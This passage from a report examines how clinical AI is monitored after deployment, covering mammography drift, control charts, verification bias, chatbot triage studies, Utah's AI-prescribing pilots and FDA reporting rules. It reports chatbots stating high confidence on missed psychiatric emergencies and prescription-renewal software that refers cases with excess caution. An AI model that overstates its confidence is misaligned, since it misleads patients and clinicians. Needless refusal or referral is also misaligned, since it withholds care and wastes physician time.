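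Google's mammography software had a similar problem in London. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial at 12 sites of two screening services in late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers had chosen the software's thresholds using images from about eight years earlier. After two weeks, the software was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers raised the thresholds, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

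Kelly and colleagues attribute the drift partly to newer X-ray machines. In their older images, the software recalled 10.9% of women X-rayed on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those X-rayed on its predecessor. The human readers were also recalling fewer healthy women than before, and cancer was more common among the women screened in the later weeks. The AUC stayed at 0.98, so the software still ranked the images well and mainly needed a new threshold. They expect that larger changes in imaging would require retraining.

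After installation, a screening programme may start inviting younger or older women, or an emergency department may begin ordering a lactate test for everyone. A change in diagnostic coding can also affect a model's measured accuracy. If a hospital starts recording milder cases as sepsis, for instance, its count of missed cases may rise even though the software gives every patient the same score as before.

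Manufacturers also change the models, as Vara did three times during PRAIM. In the United States, a predetermined change control plan lets them make certain changes that the regulator approved in advance. A new version can have the same sensitivity as the old one and still harm some patients. If each version finds 90 of 100 cancers, the new one may find the ten that the old one missed but miss ten that the old one would have found. Clinicians who had learned where the old version tended to fail would then be checking for the wrong errors.

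### Treatment that changes the outcome

Some models predict events that doctors can prevent. If a correct warning leads to treatment and the patient stays well, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a preprint by Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), examines this problem.

In this example, 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate if nobody intervenes. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. The second column shows the results if treatment prevents deterioration in half of those 80.

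| | No treatment | Treatment prevents 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Measured negative predictive value | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The model is equally good in both columns, but a hospital that relied on the figures in the second might switch off a tool that was saving patients. In one set of simulations by Ansari and colleagues, alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points. Measured sensitivity was then off by about 40% of its true value, and measured positive predictive value by about 65% of its true value.

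The most direct remedy is to hide the model's output for a random group of patients and measure its accuracy in them. But once doctors rely on the alerts, those patients may get worse care. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many cases the extra treatment prevented and add them back. In the example, adding 40 prevented cases to both the flagged cases and the total gives (40 + 40) ÷ (60 + 40), or 80%. To make this estimate, the hospital has to know how well the treatment works and how many more patients receive it because of the model. The method also assumes that treated and untreated patients do not differ in any unrecorded way, which nobody can fully test, and the researchers have tried it only in simulations.

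Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. When the definition of sepsis depends on doctors' orders, as it did in the test of Epic's revised model, an alert that prompts those orders for a patient without an infection may count as correct. Cancer models are less prone to either problem because doctors normally confirm the disease with a biopsy before starting treatment.

### Four checks, from fastest to slowest

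Hospitals can monitor a model's input data, its results, how often clinicians agree with it, and what happens to patients. The faster checks reveal less about actual errors.

| Check | Usual delay | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Minutes to days | New scanner software, poor images, missing blood tests | Data that look the same but now mean something else |
| Share of positive results | Days to weeks | Scores that move up or down | A few extra missed cases among many false alarms |
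| Agreement with clinicians | Days to months | Cases on which the model and the clinician differ | Errors that both make |
| Confirmed outcomes | Months to years | Actual missed cases and false alarms | Disease that nobody has yet found |

In Grampian, each image file recorded the software version of the machine that took it. A program that read this field could have raised an alarm on the first day after an upgrade. Such a program would have to track many versions. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 mammography systems in the United Kingdom and found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of the workstation software. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others 150%. Manufacturers store the image-processing settings in different parts of the file, so a monitoring program needs separate instructions for each brand.

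Input checks cannot show whether a change matters. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven settings, including the machine version and the force that compresses the breast. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*, such settings affected the accuracy of both radiologists and the software. A hospital that investigated every changed setting would soon have too many alarms, so it needs to know which changes affect the software's scores.

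The share of positive results is easy to count and doesn't require confirmed diagnoses. Tracking it would have revealed the jumps in Grampian, but it is a poor indicator of missed cancers. If 60 of 10,000 women have cancer and the software flags 650 women, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% reduces the number flagged only to 644, a change too small to notice. The share also depends on who attends. In the older images that Kelly and colleagues studied, the first human reader recalled 11.8% of women at their first screening and 5.5% of all women, so a month with many new attenders can look like drift.

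Comparing a system's results with clinicians' decisions gives more information about individual cases. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes a Birmingham screening service that ran Mia silently alongside its two human readers for eight months. The service reviewed the cases on which Mia and the readers disagreed, and those that both flagged for recall. It did not review the cases that both marked as normal, so any cancer in them would have gone unnoticed.

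Clinicians who see the software's answer before deciding may follow it even when it is wrong, so their agreement with the software can stay high while its accuracy falls. When the software works autonomously, there is no clinician's reading to compare with its answer unless the hospital arranges for someone to read a sample of cases.

Confirmed outcomes are the most accurate check on a model but can take years. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring an earlier outcome as well. For a model that predicts survival at 30 days, a hospital could check how well the scores predict survival at five days. This works only while the two outcomes remain closely linked. Breast screening has no such early sign of a missed cancer, although the size of tumours found at the next screening round could help reveal missed cancers later.

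### A control chart for positive results

A control chart helps staff distinguish a real change from ordinary monthly variation. To set one up, the hospital chooses a stable period as its baseline, for instance a year in which the model flagged 11% of women. It then calculates how far a month's figure would stray by chance. With 1,000 screens a month, the standard error is

√(0.11 × 0.89 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0099,

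or about one percentage point. The control limits lie three standard errors on either side of the baseline, at 8% and 14%. Staff plot the share of women flagged each month and investigate any point outside the limits. If they find a lasting cause and change the threshold, they start again with a new baseline.

These limits would have worked quite well at Grampian. Mia's monthly rates were all within them before the upgrades and all far above them afterwards.

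The chart takes much longer to reveal a small change. If the true share rises from 11% to 12%, a monthly point will exceed 14% only about once in three years. Adding a second rule, to investigate after eight consecutive months on the same side of the baseline, shortens the average wait to less than 20 months. Updating the baseline every month would be a mistake, because the limits would move with a gradual drift and the chart would never detect it.

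False alarms limit how many charts a hospital can run. On a single chart, chance alone puts a point outside the limits about once in 370 months. With 50 charts for different machines and measurements, staff would get a false alarm roughly every seven months, which is tolerable. In practice they would get more, because the mix of patients also changes from month to month. Kelly and colleagues found large swings from week to week in London.

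### Missed cases that nobody looks for

Most people whom a model classifies as healthy never have a biopsy or another test that could show whether the result was right. A hospital that counts only the cases it knows about therefore leaves out many of the misses and overestimates the model's sensitivity, an error statisticians call verification bias.

The effect can be large, as it was with the London researchers' older images. Kelly and colleagues followed 115,973 women for up to 39 months after a screening. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the percentages they report.

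| When the cancer was found | Cancers | Flagged by the software at the first screening |
|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 876 | about 800 (91%) |
| Between screenings | 336 | 84 (25%) |
| At the next screening | 789 | about 198 (25%) |
| Total | 2,001 | about 1,082 (54%) |

A hospital that stopped at the first row would report a sensitivity of 91%, while the full follow-up gives 54%. The lower figure understates the system's sensitivity, since some of the later cancers had not yet formed or were invisible at the first screening. The first human reader reached only 44% on the same measure. The system's sensitivity for cancers that someone could have found is between 54% and 91%, but the exact value is unknown.

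Suppose software reads 100,000 screening scans that include 600 cancers, flagging 540 and missing 60. If only ten of the missed cancers have come to light so far, the hospital will calculate a sensitivity of 540 ÷ 550, or 98%, when the true figure is 540 ÷ 600, or 90%. The hospital can correct this sooner by having radiologists re-read a random sample of the scans that the software called normal.

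The software called about 93,500 of these scans normal. If radiologists checked a random sample of 5,000 of them and missed no cancers, they would find about three on average. Scaled up, three in 5,000 gives 56 missed cancers and a sensitivity of 91%, close to the truth. But with only three cases, the number of missed cancers could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 164, and the sensitivity from 77% to 98%.

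The hospital can learn more from the same number of readings by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. It might re-read one in five of the scans that scored just below the threshold and one in 50 of the rest. Each cancer found in the first group then counts as five, and each in the second as 50. The sample must still include some of the lowest-scoring scans, because a fault such as the wrong image reaching the model could give a large tumour a score near zero.

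Re-reading 5,000 mammograms would take one radiologist about 54 hours at 39 seconds per scan, the time PRAIM recorded for images tagged normal. The radiologist should not know that the software classified them all as normal, so the hospital has to mix in some positive scans, which adds to the time. The radiologist will still miss tumours that are too faint to see, and only later follow-up can find those.

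### How many cancers a hospital needs

Even with perfect follow-up, a hospital needs many cancers to recognise a fall in sensitivity. The number depends on the expected sensitivity p₀, the lower sensitivity p₁ that it wants to detect, and how sure it wants to be. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a 5% two-sided test, the formula is

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)².

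With p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.8, the numerator is (0.588 + 0.337)², or 0.855. Dividing by 0.01 gives 86 confirmed cancers. At six cancers per 1,000 screens, the hospital needs about 14,000 screens.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cancers needed | Screens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 316 | 53,000 |
| 80% | 86 | 14,000 |
| 70% | 24 | 4,000 |

The Grampian dataset contained about 18,600 screens a year, so 14,000 screens would take about nine months. The missed cancers can then take three years to appear in the United Kingdom, where women are invited for screening every three years. If the service kept using the software throughout, a ten-point fall would cause it to miss about 40 extra cancers before it could confirm the problem this way.

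The formula also treats the original 90% as exact. A hospital comparing two of its own periods, where both results are uncertain, needs about 200 cancers in each. Getting separate results for groups of patients takes even longer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity in one group to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their two months in London yielded 73 cancers in total.

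Hospitals can collect enough cases to detect a change sooner by pooling their results in a registry, such as the one the American College of Radiology runs. Vara's customers in Germany together screen 14,000 women in less than two days. But a fault at a single site may barely change the pooled figure. If 20 sites of equal size all start at 90% and one drops to 60%, the average falls only to 88.5%.

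### Vara's automatic return to human reading

In Vara's autonomous mode, a system called ATMON can return a site to human reading. According to Vara, ATMON checks the threshold and the mammography hardware at each site, the technical health of the system, and the rates of recall and cancer detection against set limits. The company says it has tracked every case in clinical use since 2019.

Automatic return to human reading is sensible because it does not depend on a busy manager noticing a chart. It would probably work well for a sudden change like the one in Grampian. But this description comes from the company itself, and its announcement does not include the limits or how often a site has gone back to human reading.

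The signals that Vara names would also reveal little about cancers in the scans that nobody reads. In PRAIM, about 10 cancers per 100,000 women were in the scans tagged normal. If a fault raised this to 50, a site that screened 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer, would find 55 cancers instead of 59, but such a count commonly varies by eight in either direction by chance alone. To detect the fault within months, someone would have to read a sample of the scans tagged normal. A site that returned to human reading would also need to check the scans it had recently released unread, since the switch protects only women screened afterwards.

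The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists the agency's research projects on recognising inputs unlike those a model has processed before, tracking drift and accuracy, and evaluating models across several hospitals. The agency gives no results there.

### AEGIS and the decision to install an update

AEGIS, a framework from the Karolinska Institute, uses monitoring results to guide decisions about updates. It assesses separately whether a new version is fit to install and whether the version already in use is still safe. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues described it in a March 2026 preprint, *AEGIS*, and Newsbeast reports that the study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 October.

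The framework keeps one set of patients aside permanently and tests every new version on it. New patients serve first to test for drift and later as training data. For a trial on sepsis, the researchers set these rules, which AEGIS applies from the top down:

| Decision on the new version | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 65% |
| Send for clinical review | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or results too far below those of the first approved version |
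| Approve with extra monitoring | 30% to 70% of the input measurements have shifted, or there are concerns about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above |

A separate alarm sounds if the version in use does badly on new patients, or if more than 90% of the measurements have shifted.

Comparing each update with the first approved version guards against slow decline. If each update only had to come within two percentage points of the one before, five updates could together lose ten points without any of them failing the test.

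Afdideh and colleagues simulated 11 rounds of updates using the records of 20,336 intensive-care patients from one hospital, with 4,067 of the patients set aside as a permanent test set. AEGIS approved eight versions outright, approved one with extra monitoring, sent one for review and rejected the last, whose sensitivity had fallen to 42.8%. The alarm sounded twice, the second time in the final round. Because AEGIS also rejected that round's version, the hospital had no safe version to use. Staff would then have to work without the model, so a hospital needs a plan for that before it installs one.

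The simulation shows that the rules can run, but not that they protect patients. The model identified sepsis using data from each patient's whole stay, which a hospital would not have until the stay ended, and the researchers call their thresholds illustrative. The rules also leave a gap between extra monitoring and the alarm. A shift in half of the measurements triggers extra monitoring, but a shift in 80% is too large for that rule and too small for the alarm. If the new version passed the accuracy tests, AEGIS would approve it without a warning.

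Two of the three conditions for the alarm also require confirmed diagnoses in new patients. Like any other system, AEGIS therefore has to wait for those diagnoses and has difficulty with cases that nobody found. Newsbeast describes AEGIS as a support tool that leaves decisions to manufacturers and regulators.

### How many hospitals test their models, and who pays

In the United States, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that 82% assessed it for accuracy, 74% assessed it for bias, and 79% monitored it after installation.

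The figures were lower a year earlier. The University of Minnesota's *Research Brief* reports that about 65% of 2,425 hospitals analyzed from a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Practice may have improved, but the two analyses may also have counted evaluations differently.

Even the higher figures provide little information about diagnostic errors. The hospitals reported their own practices, and a hospital could answer yes after testing a single model. ASTP notes that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models. The surveys also cover software for billing and scheduling, and a hospital that reports monitoring a model may only count its alerts.

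Hospitals seem to pay much of the cost of testing. *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that hospitals with higher operating margins, their own model developers or membership of a larger health system were more likely to test for bias. The University of Minnesota found that hospitals that bought their models from outside developers were less likely to evaluate them, although these hospitals know the least about how the models work. Harvey (2026) argues in *Sharp focus* that new monitoring duties will help patients only if someone enforces and funds them.

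A manufacturer can spread the cost of monitoring software over all its customers and can see when the same fault appears at several sites. But it has a commercial reason to set generous limits, and it usually cannot find out which patients later fell ill, so hospitals or a national registry have to supply those diagnoses. A purchase contract could require the manufacturer to pay for an annual re-reading of randomly chosen negative cases, with the hospital choosing the sample and keeping the results.

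## Diagnoses given directly to patients by chatbots and apps

When someone at home asks a chatbot about chest pain, no clinician sees the exchange. The patient chooses which symptoms to mention, and the chatbot may answer questions its maker never tested. A hospital monitoring a model has the images the model read and can eventually learn what happened to the patients, but nobody collects comparable information about chatbot users at home. If the advice is wrong, only the patient could notice, and they may not know enough to do so.

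A chatbot may give wrong advice even when a patient fully describes the symptoms of a heart attack. Errors also occur when the patient leaves out a symptom, such as arm pain, or misunderstands correct advice. Studies in which researchers type full case descriptions into a chatbot measure only the first kind of error.

### Members of the public using chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues measured both kinds of error in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read a description of a medical problem, then said what might be wrong and where they would seek care. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

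When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Nearly all the failures to name the condition therefore arose in the conversation between participant and chatbot. Some participants gave the chatbot only part of the description, and others did not pick the right condition from several that it suggested. But the models' advice on where to seek care was wrong in about 44% of cases even when they were given every detail.

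The participants were acting out a scenario, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully. Newer models have replaced all three chatbots, and a model that asks more follow-up questions might miss fewer relevant details.

### ChatGPT Health's advice on urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. That month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how urgently it told people to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Its advice could be wrong by being not urgent enough (under-triage) or too urgent (over-triage).

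The researchers typed in 30 scenarios, each with and without measurements such as laboratory results. They entered each version in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race and sex, which produced 960 responses. Three physicians had set the correct answers. The table covers the half of the responses for which only one answer was acceptable.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
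|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 51.6% is 33 of 64 responses to two scenarios. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. It gave the right advice in all 128 responses to a separate set of unmistakable emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta). Overall, it under-triaged 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. The results show a weakness with emergencies that are still developing, but six scenarios are too few to estimate how often it would miss emergencies in general.

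ChatGPT Health over-triaged much more often without measurements, sending 95.3% of the home-care cases to a doctor when it had only symptoms and history, compared with 34.4% when it also had measurements. Most people at home don't have these measurements. Over-triage wastes patients' time and money and takes appointments from others, though some of it is defensible. For example, ChatGPT Health over-triaged a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding in 31 of 32 responses, but some doctors might also want to see that patient.

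Details the patient added could also affect the answer. In borderline cases, a remark that played down the symptoms raised the number of shifted recommendations from 8 to 32 out of 240. In one scenario where a person had thought of a method of suicide, ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis message all 16 times when the description contained only symptoms and history, but never when it also included laboratory results and vital signs.

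### The same emergencies with newer models

The tested version of ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5-mini. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same cases on six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also varied the wording and the form of the answer. The table shows the results for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

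| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

Every free-text answer counted as under-triage was in the category "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not do the checks. That advice is reasonable if the patient follows it, but a patient who remembers only "be seen today" may wait too long.

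The answer format could also have the opposite effect. In a separate asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care 25 times out of 25 in free text but never when it had to choose a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the 51.6% figure depends heavily on how the original researchers ran the test. They acknowledge that their own design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

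A doctor on their team doubted that the asthma case was an emergency, because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the version with measurements, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was raised and their peak flow was about 62% of their usual best. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat these as signs of approaching respiratory failure. The measurements strengthen the case for going to the emergency department, but a patient at home would not have the carbon dioxide reading.

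Both studies scored the chatbot's first reply as its final advice. Yet 60% of the free-text replies gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% included a question for the patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore call for tests with scripted patient answers. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, so their results do not show whether the product has improved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since.

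A chatbot's stated confidence is little help in spotting its mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots under-triaged 23 psychiatric emergencies and rated their confidence as high in every case. They also rated it as high in 95.6% of all answers that included a confidence rating.

### Apple's hypertension notice

An Apple Watch can notify its wearer of possible high blood pressure without the wearer describing any symptoms. The FDA cleared the feature in September 2025. The watch's optical sensor records how the blood vessels respond to each heartbeat, and software looks for signs of high blood pressure in 30 days of readings. In Apple's validation study, the feature flagged 41.2% of participants who had high blood pressure and wrongly flagged 7.7% of those who did not.

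Suppose 1,000 people wear the watch and 300 have undiagnosed hypertension. The watch notifies about 124 of the 300, and 54 of the other 700. About seven in ten notices are therefore correct. A blood-pressure cuff can identify the false alarms.

Not getting a notice is much less informative than getting one. Of the 822 people who get no notice, 176 (21%) have hypertension. The lack of a notice lowers a wearer's risk only from 30% to 21%, so anyone who would otherwise have had their blood pressure measured should still have it measured.

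### Nolla's acne prescriptions in Utah

Four pilots in Utah let software issue prescriptions, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Nolla Health's pilot covers first prescriptions for acne, and those from Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI cover renewals. The office can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees.

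Nolla Health, a New York company, began issuing first prescriptions for acne on 5 October 2026, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The patient answers a medical questionnaire and scans their face with a phone. The software scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists "hard stops", including severe acne, pregnancy and being under 18, at which the software must block the request or refer the patient to a clinician.

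At first, two Utah physicians must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. Once the physicians agree with at least 95% of the software's decisions and it has missed no hard stops, Nolla can apply to have them review prescriptions weekly, after they are sent. Later, physicians check a monthly sample of at least 10%. HealthDay reports that the first stage covers 100 patients and the second 400, while KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* gives about 500 for the second. According to the state's page, the first change requires agreement across "hundreds of cases", which seems to conflict with HealthDay's figure of 100 patients for the first stage.

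Nolla must send the state monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports. If a severe adverse event occurs, it must report the event within 24 hours and return to full physician review. According to Digital Trends, the company says clinicians approve more than 97% of its software's prescriptions. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* gives a figure of more than 96% in internal tests, but neither figure comes from the pilot.

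The first stage should reveal common mistakes, but a fault that affects one patient in 200 has a 61% chance of not appearing among 100 patients. Under the later 10% sampling, nine out of ten wrong prescriptions would not be routinely checked.

Agreement between physicians and software also cannot show what the patient left out, because the reviewing physicians presumably see the same photographs and answers. A woman who does not yet know she is pregnant will answer that she is not, and both may approve a cream she should not use.

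### Doctronic's renewals

Doctronic's software renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. It has to judge whether the patient's condition has changed, though it doesn't diagnose new diseases. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The software compares the label with a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician.

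The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. This table compares those terms, including a later amendment, with Nolla's.

| | Nolla | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approval in advance | First 100 patients | First 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines |
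| Review of every case afterwards | Next 400 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Later sampling | At least 10% a month | 5% to 10% a month |
| Regular reports | Monthly and quarterly | Monthly |
| Reports of harm | Severe events within 24 hours | Harm the company becomes aware of, with no deadline in the reporting clause |

The agreement originally let Doctronic end advance approval after 250 patients in total. The amendment is an improvement, because 250 renewals mostly for blood-pressure tablets would provide little information about blood thinners, which are also on the list. The state has removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, for headaches, and flecainide, for abnormal heart rhythms.

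The state published a short update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after the software had been in use for about three months. A physician was still approving every renewal. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic's analysis rated disagreements between the software and clinicians as at most "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found weaknesses in the system that people could exploit. The state had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

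In *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, Utah officials reported that clinicians agreed with the software about as often as with each other, and that the software was generally too cautious. The slides give no percentages. Overcaution protects patients, but each unnecessary referral takes physician time that the pilot is supposed to save. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and continuing beyond it requires a decision by the state.

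### Access to care and the physicians' objections

Supporters argue that without these services, many patients would wait or go without treatment. Nolla says the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and that 11 counties have no dermatologist, according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*. Its app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50, HealthDay reports, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Delay can also harm patients, such as those who run out of blood-pressure tablets because nobody answers the clinic's telephone.

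Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot in April 2026. The state refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Pilot*, 2026). That review addresses the board's concern only for the pilot's first stage. The state has since given the board a larger role, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools should not practise medicine on their own, according to HealthDay.

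Just after the FDA relaxed its guidance on decision-support software, Goodman and Morgan (2026) argued in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research more than ever* that once physicians stop approving each case, the software itself has to recognise the difficult ones and flag them for human help. They say current AI does this poorly. The high confidence ratings on missed psychiatric emergencies support their concern. Fixed rules, such as Nolla's hard stops, reduce the problem, but only for dangers that someone listed in advance and that the patient reports.

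Responsibility is also less clear than the state suggests. Its question-and-answer page says that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". But under the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the software authorised, though patients can still sue.

Acne is a sensible first test because the creams usually cause only redness, dryness and peeling. A year without serious harm would therefore be weak evidence for letting software prescribe riskier drugs. Doctronic's renewals carry more risk, and the company may never learn of the worst outcomes. A patient who has a stroke after a wrong renewal will go to a hospital that may not know software renewed the prescription. To find such cases, the state would have to check hospital records for the pilot's patients, including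 patients whose renewals nobody reviewed.

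## United States: incident reports, recalls and monitoring duties

In the last stage of its acne pilot, Utah requires physicians to check at least a tenth of the software's prescriptions each month, whether or not anyone has complained. Federal medical device rules include no general requirement to check a sample of a diagnostic model's results. They mostly require companies and hospitals to report harm once they learn of it, so a missed diagnosis that nobody notices goes unreported.

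### Who must report, and by when

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists different duties for manufacturers and for the places that use their devices.

| | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction that harmed nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA within 30 days | To the FDA within 30 days | To the FDA within 30 days, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
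| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | To the manufacturer within 10 working days, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty |
| Doctor's office | No duty | No duty | No duty |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines an injury as serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. Blindness from untreated retinopathy would qualify, and a cancer that became life-threatening because software missed it presumably would too.

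The manufacturer must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause, under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*. It has only five working days to report if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Under eCFR's *In which circumstances must I submit a 5-day report?*, a company may discover this need through trend analysis, so a pattern in the results it tracks can trigger the deadline even without a single dramatic case. Reports can still arrive late. iRhythm reported two deaths to the FDA 11 and 13 months after learning of them.

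The last row of the table matters most for autonomous systems. IDx-DR was built for family doctors, and the Code of Federal Regulations excludes doctors' offices from the reporting duty, along with optometrists' offices, nurse practitioners' offices and employee health clinics. The system is therefore used largely in places that don't have to report it when a patient loses her sight after a negative result. Her doctor can still report voluntarily, and a complaint to the manufacturer would trigger the manufacturer's own reporting duty. But the hospital that later treats her may not know that software analyzed her photographs.

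### Why one missed diagnosis often leads to no report

The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) explains that a device can contribute to a serious injury without malfunctioning, and that mentioning a complication on the label doesn't exempt the manufacturer from reporting it. The duty to report also covers harm that a failed diagnostic device causes indirectly. If a company learns that its software classified a mammogram as normal and that the woman's cancer then became life-threatening, it would usually have to report the case, even if the software was performing at its stated accuracy.

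Few missed cases lead to a report. The patient first has to be diagnosed some other way, and someone then has to look back at the earlier scan and discover that software read it. Even then, no report is due if a medically qualified person reasonably concludes that the device did not contribute to the harm. With a fast-growing cancer, for example, a doctor might decide that earlier treatment would have made no difference. The FDA accepts physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers for this judgement, and the company has to keep a record of the reasons for it.

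If no one has been seriously harmed, the manufacturer has to report an error only if it was a malfunction. The regulation defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications, including the claims on the label, or otherwise to perform as intended. Attaching a scan to the wrong patient clearly qualifies, but a single missed case usually doesn't, because a system with a labelled sensitivity of 87% is expected to miss about 13 of every 100 people with the disease. Only a count over many confirmed cases can show that sensitivity has fallen below the labelled figure, and the reporting rules don't require anyone to do that count.

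Suppose software reads the scans of 1,000 people with a disease and misses 130 of them. Forty of those 130 suffer serious harm before they are diagnosed. Their doctors learn of the software's part in ten of those cases, and the FDA receives two reports. If the software's sensitivity then falls from 87% to 74%, the number of missed cases doubles to 260, and at the same rates the FDA receives four reports. When two reports are expected, chance alone produces four or more about one time in seven, so the agency would have little reason to suspect a change.

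Outside researchers also could not easily tell that all four reports came from one hospital, because the FDA removes the hospital's identity before publishing a report.

Near misses also go unrecorded. If a radiologist spots a tumour that the software missed, the hospital has no duty to report the software's error to anyone. An American hospital also would not have to file a report if its software's recall rate tripled after a scanner upgrade, as happened in Grampian.

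### Corrections and recalls

A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting, according to eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*. A correction leaves the device where it is and can be a modification, an adjustment, a new label or patient monitoring. A software update can therefore be a correction, and a recall doesn't always mean that a hospital stops using the software. In the Philips recall, for instance, the company wrote to doctors and offered to reprocess recordings. The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* describes a recall as a voluntary action by the company.

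eCFR's *General Provisions* exempts changes that improve a device's performance without reducing a risk to health. This distinction is awkward for a diagnostic model. Suppose an update raises sensitivity for cancer from 87% to 90%. The company can call this an improvement to a product that already met its specification. But the update also finds three more of every 100 cancers, which seems a clear reduction in risk to patients.

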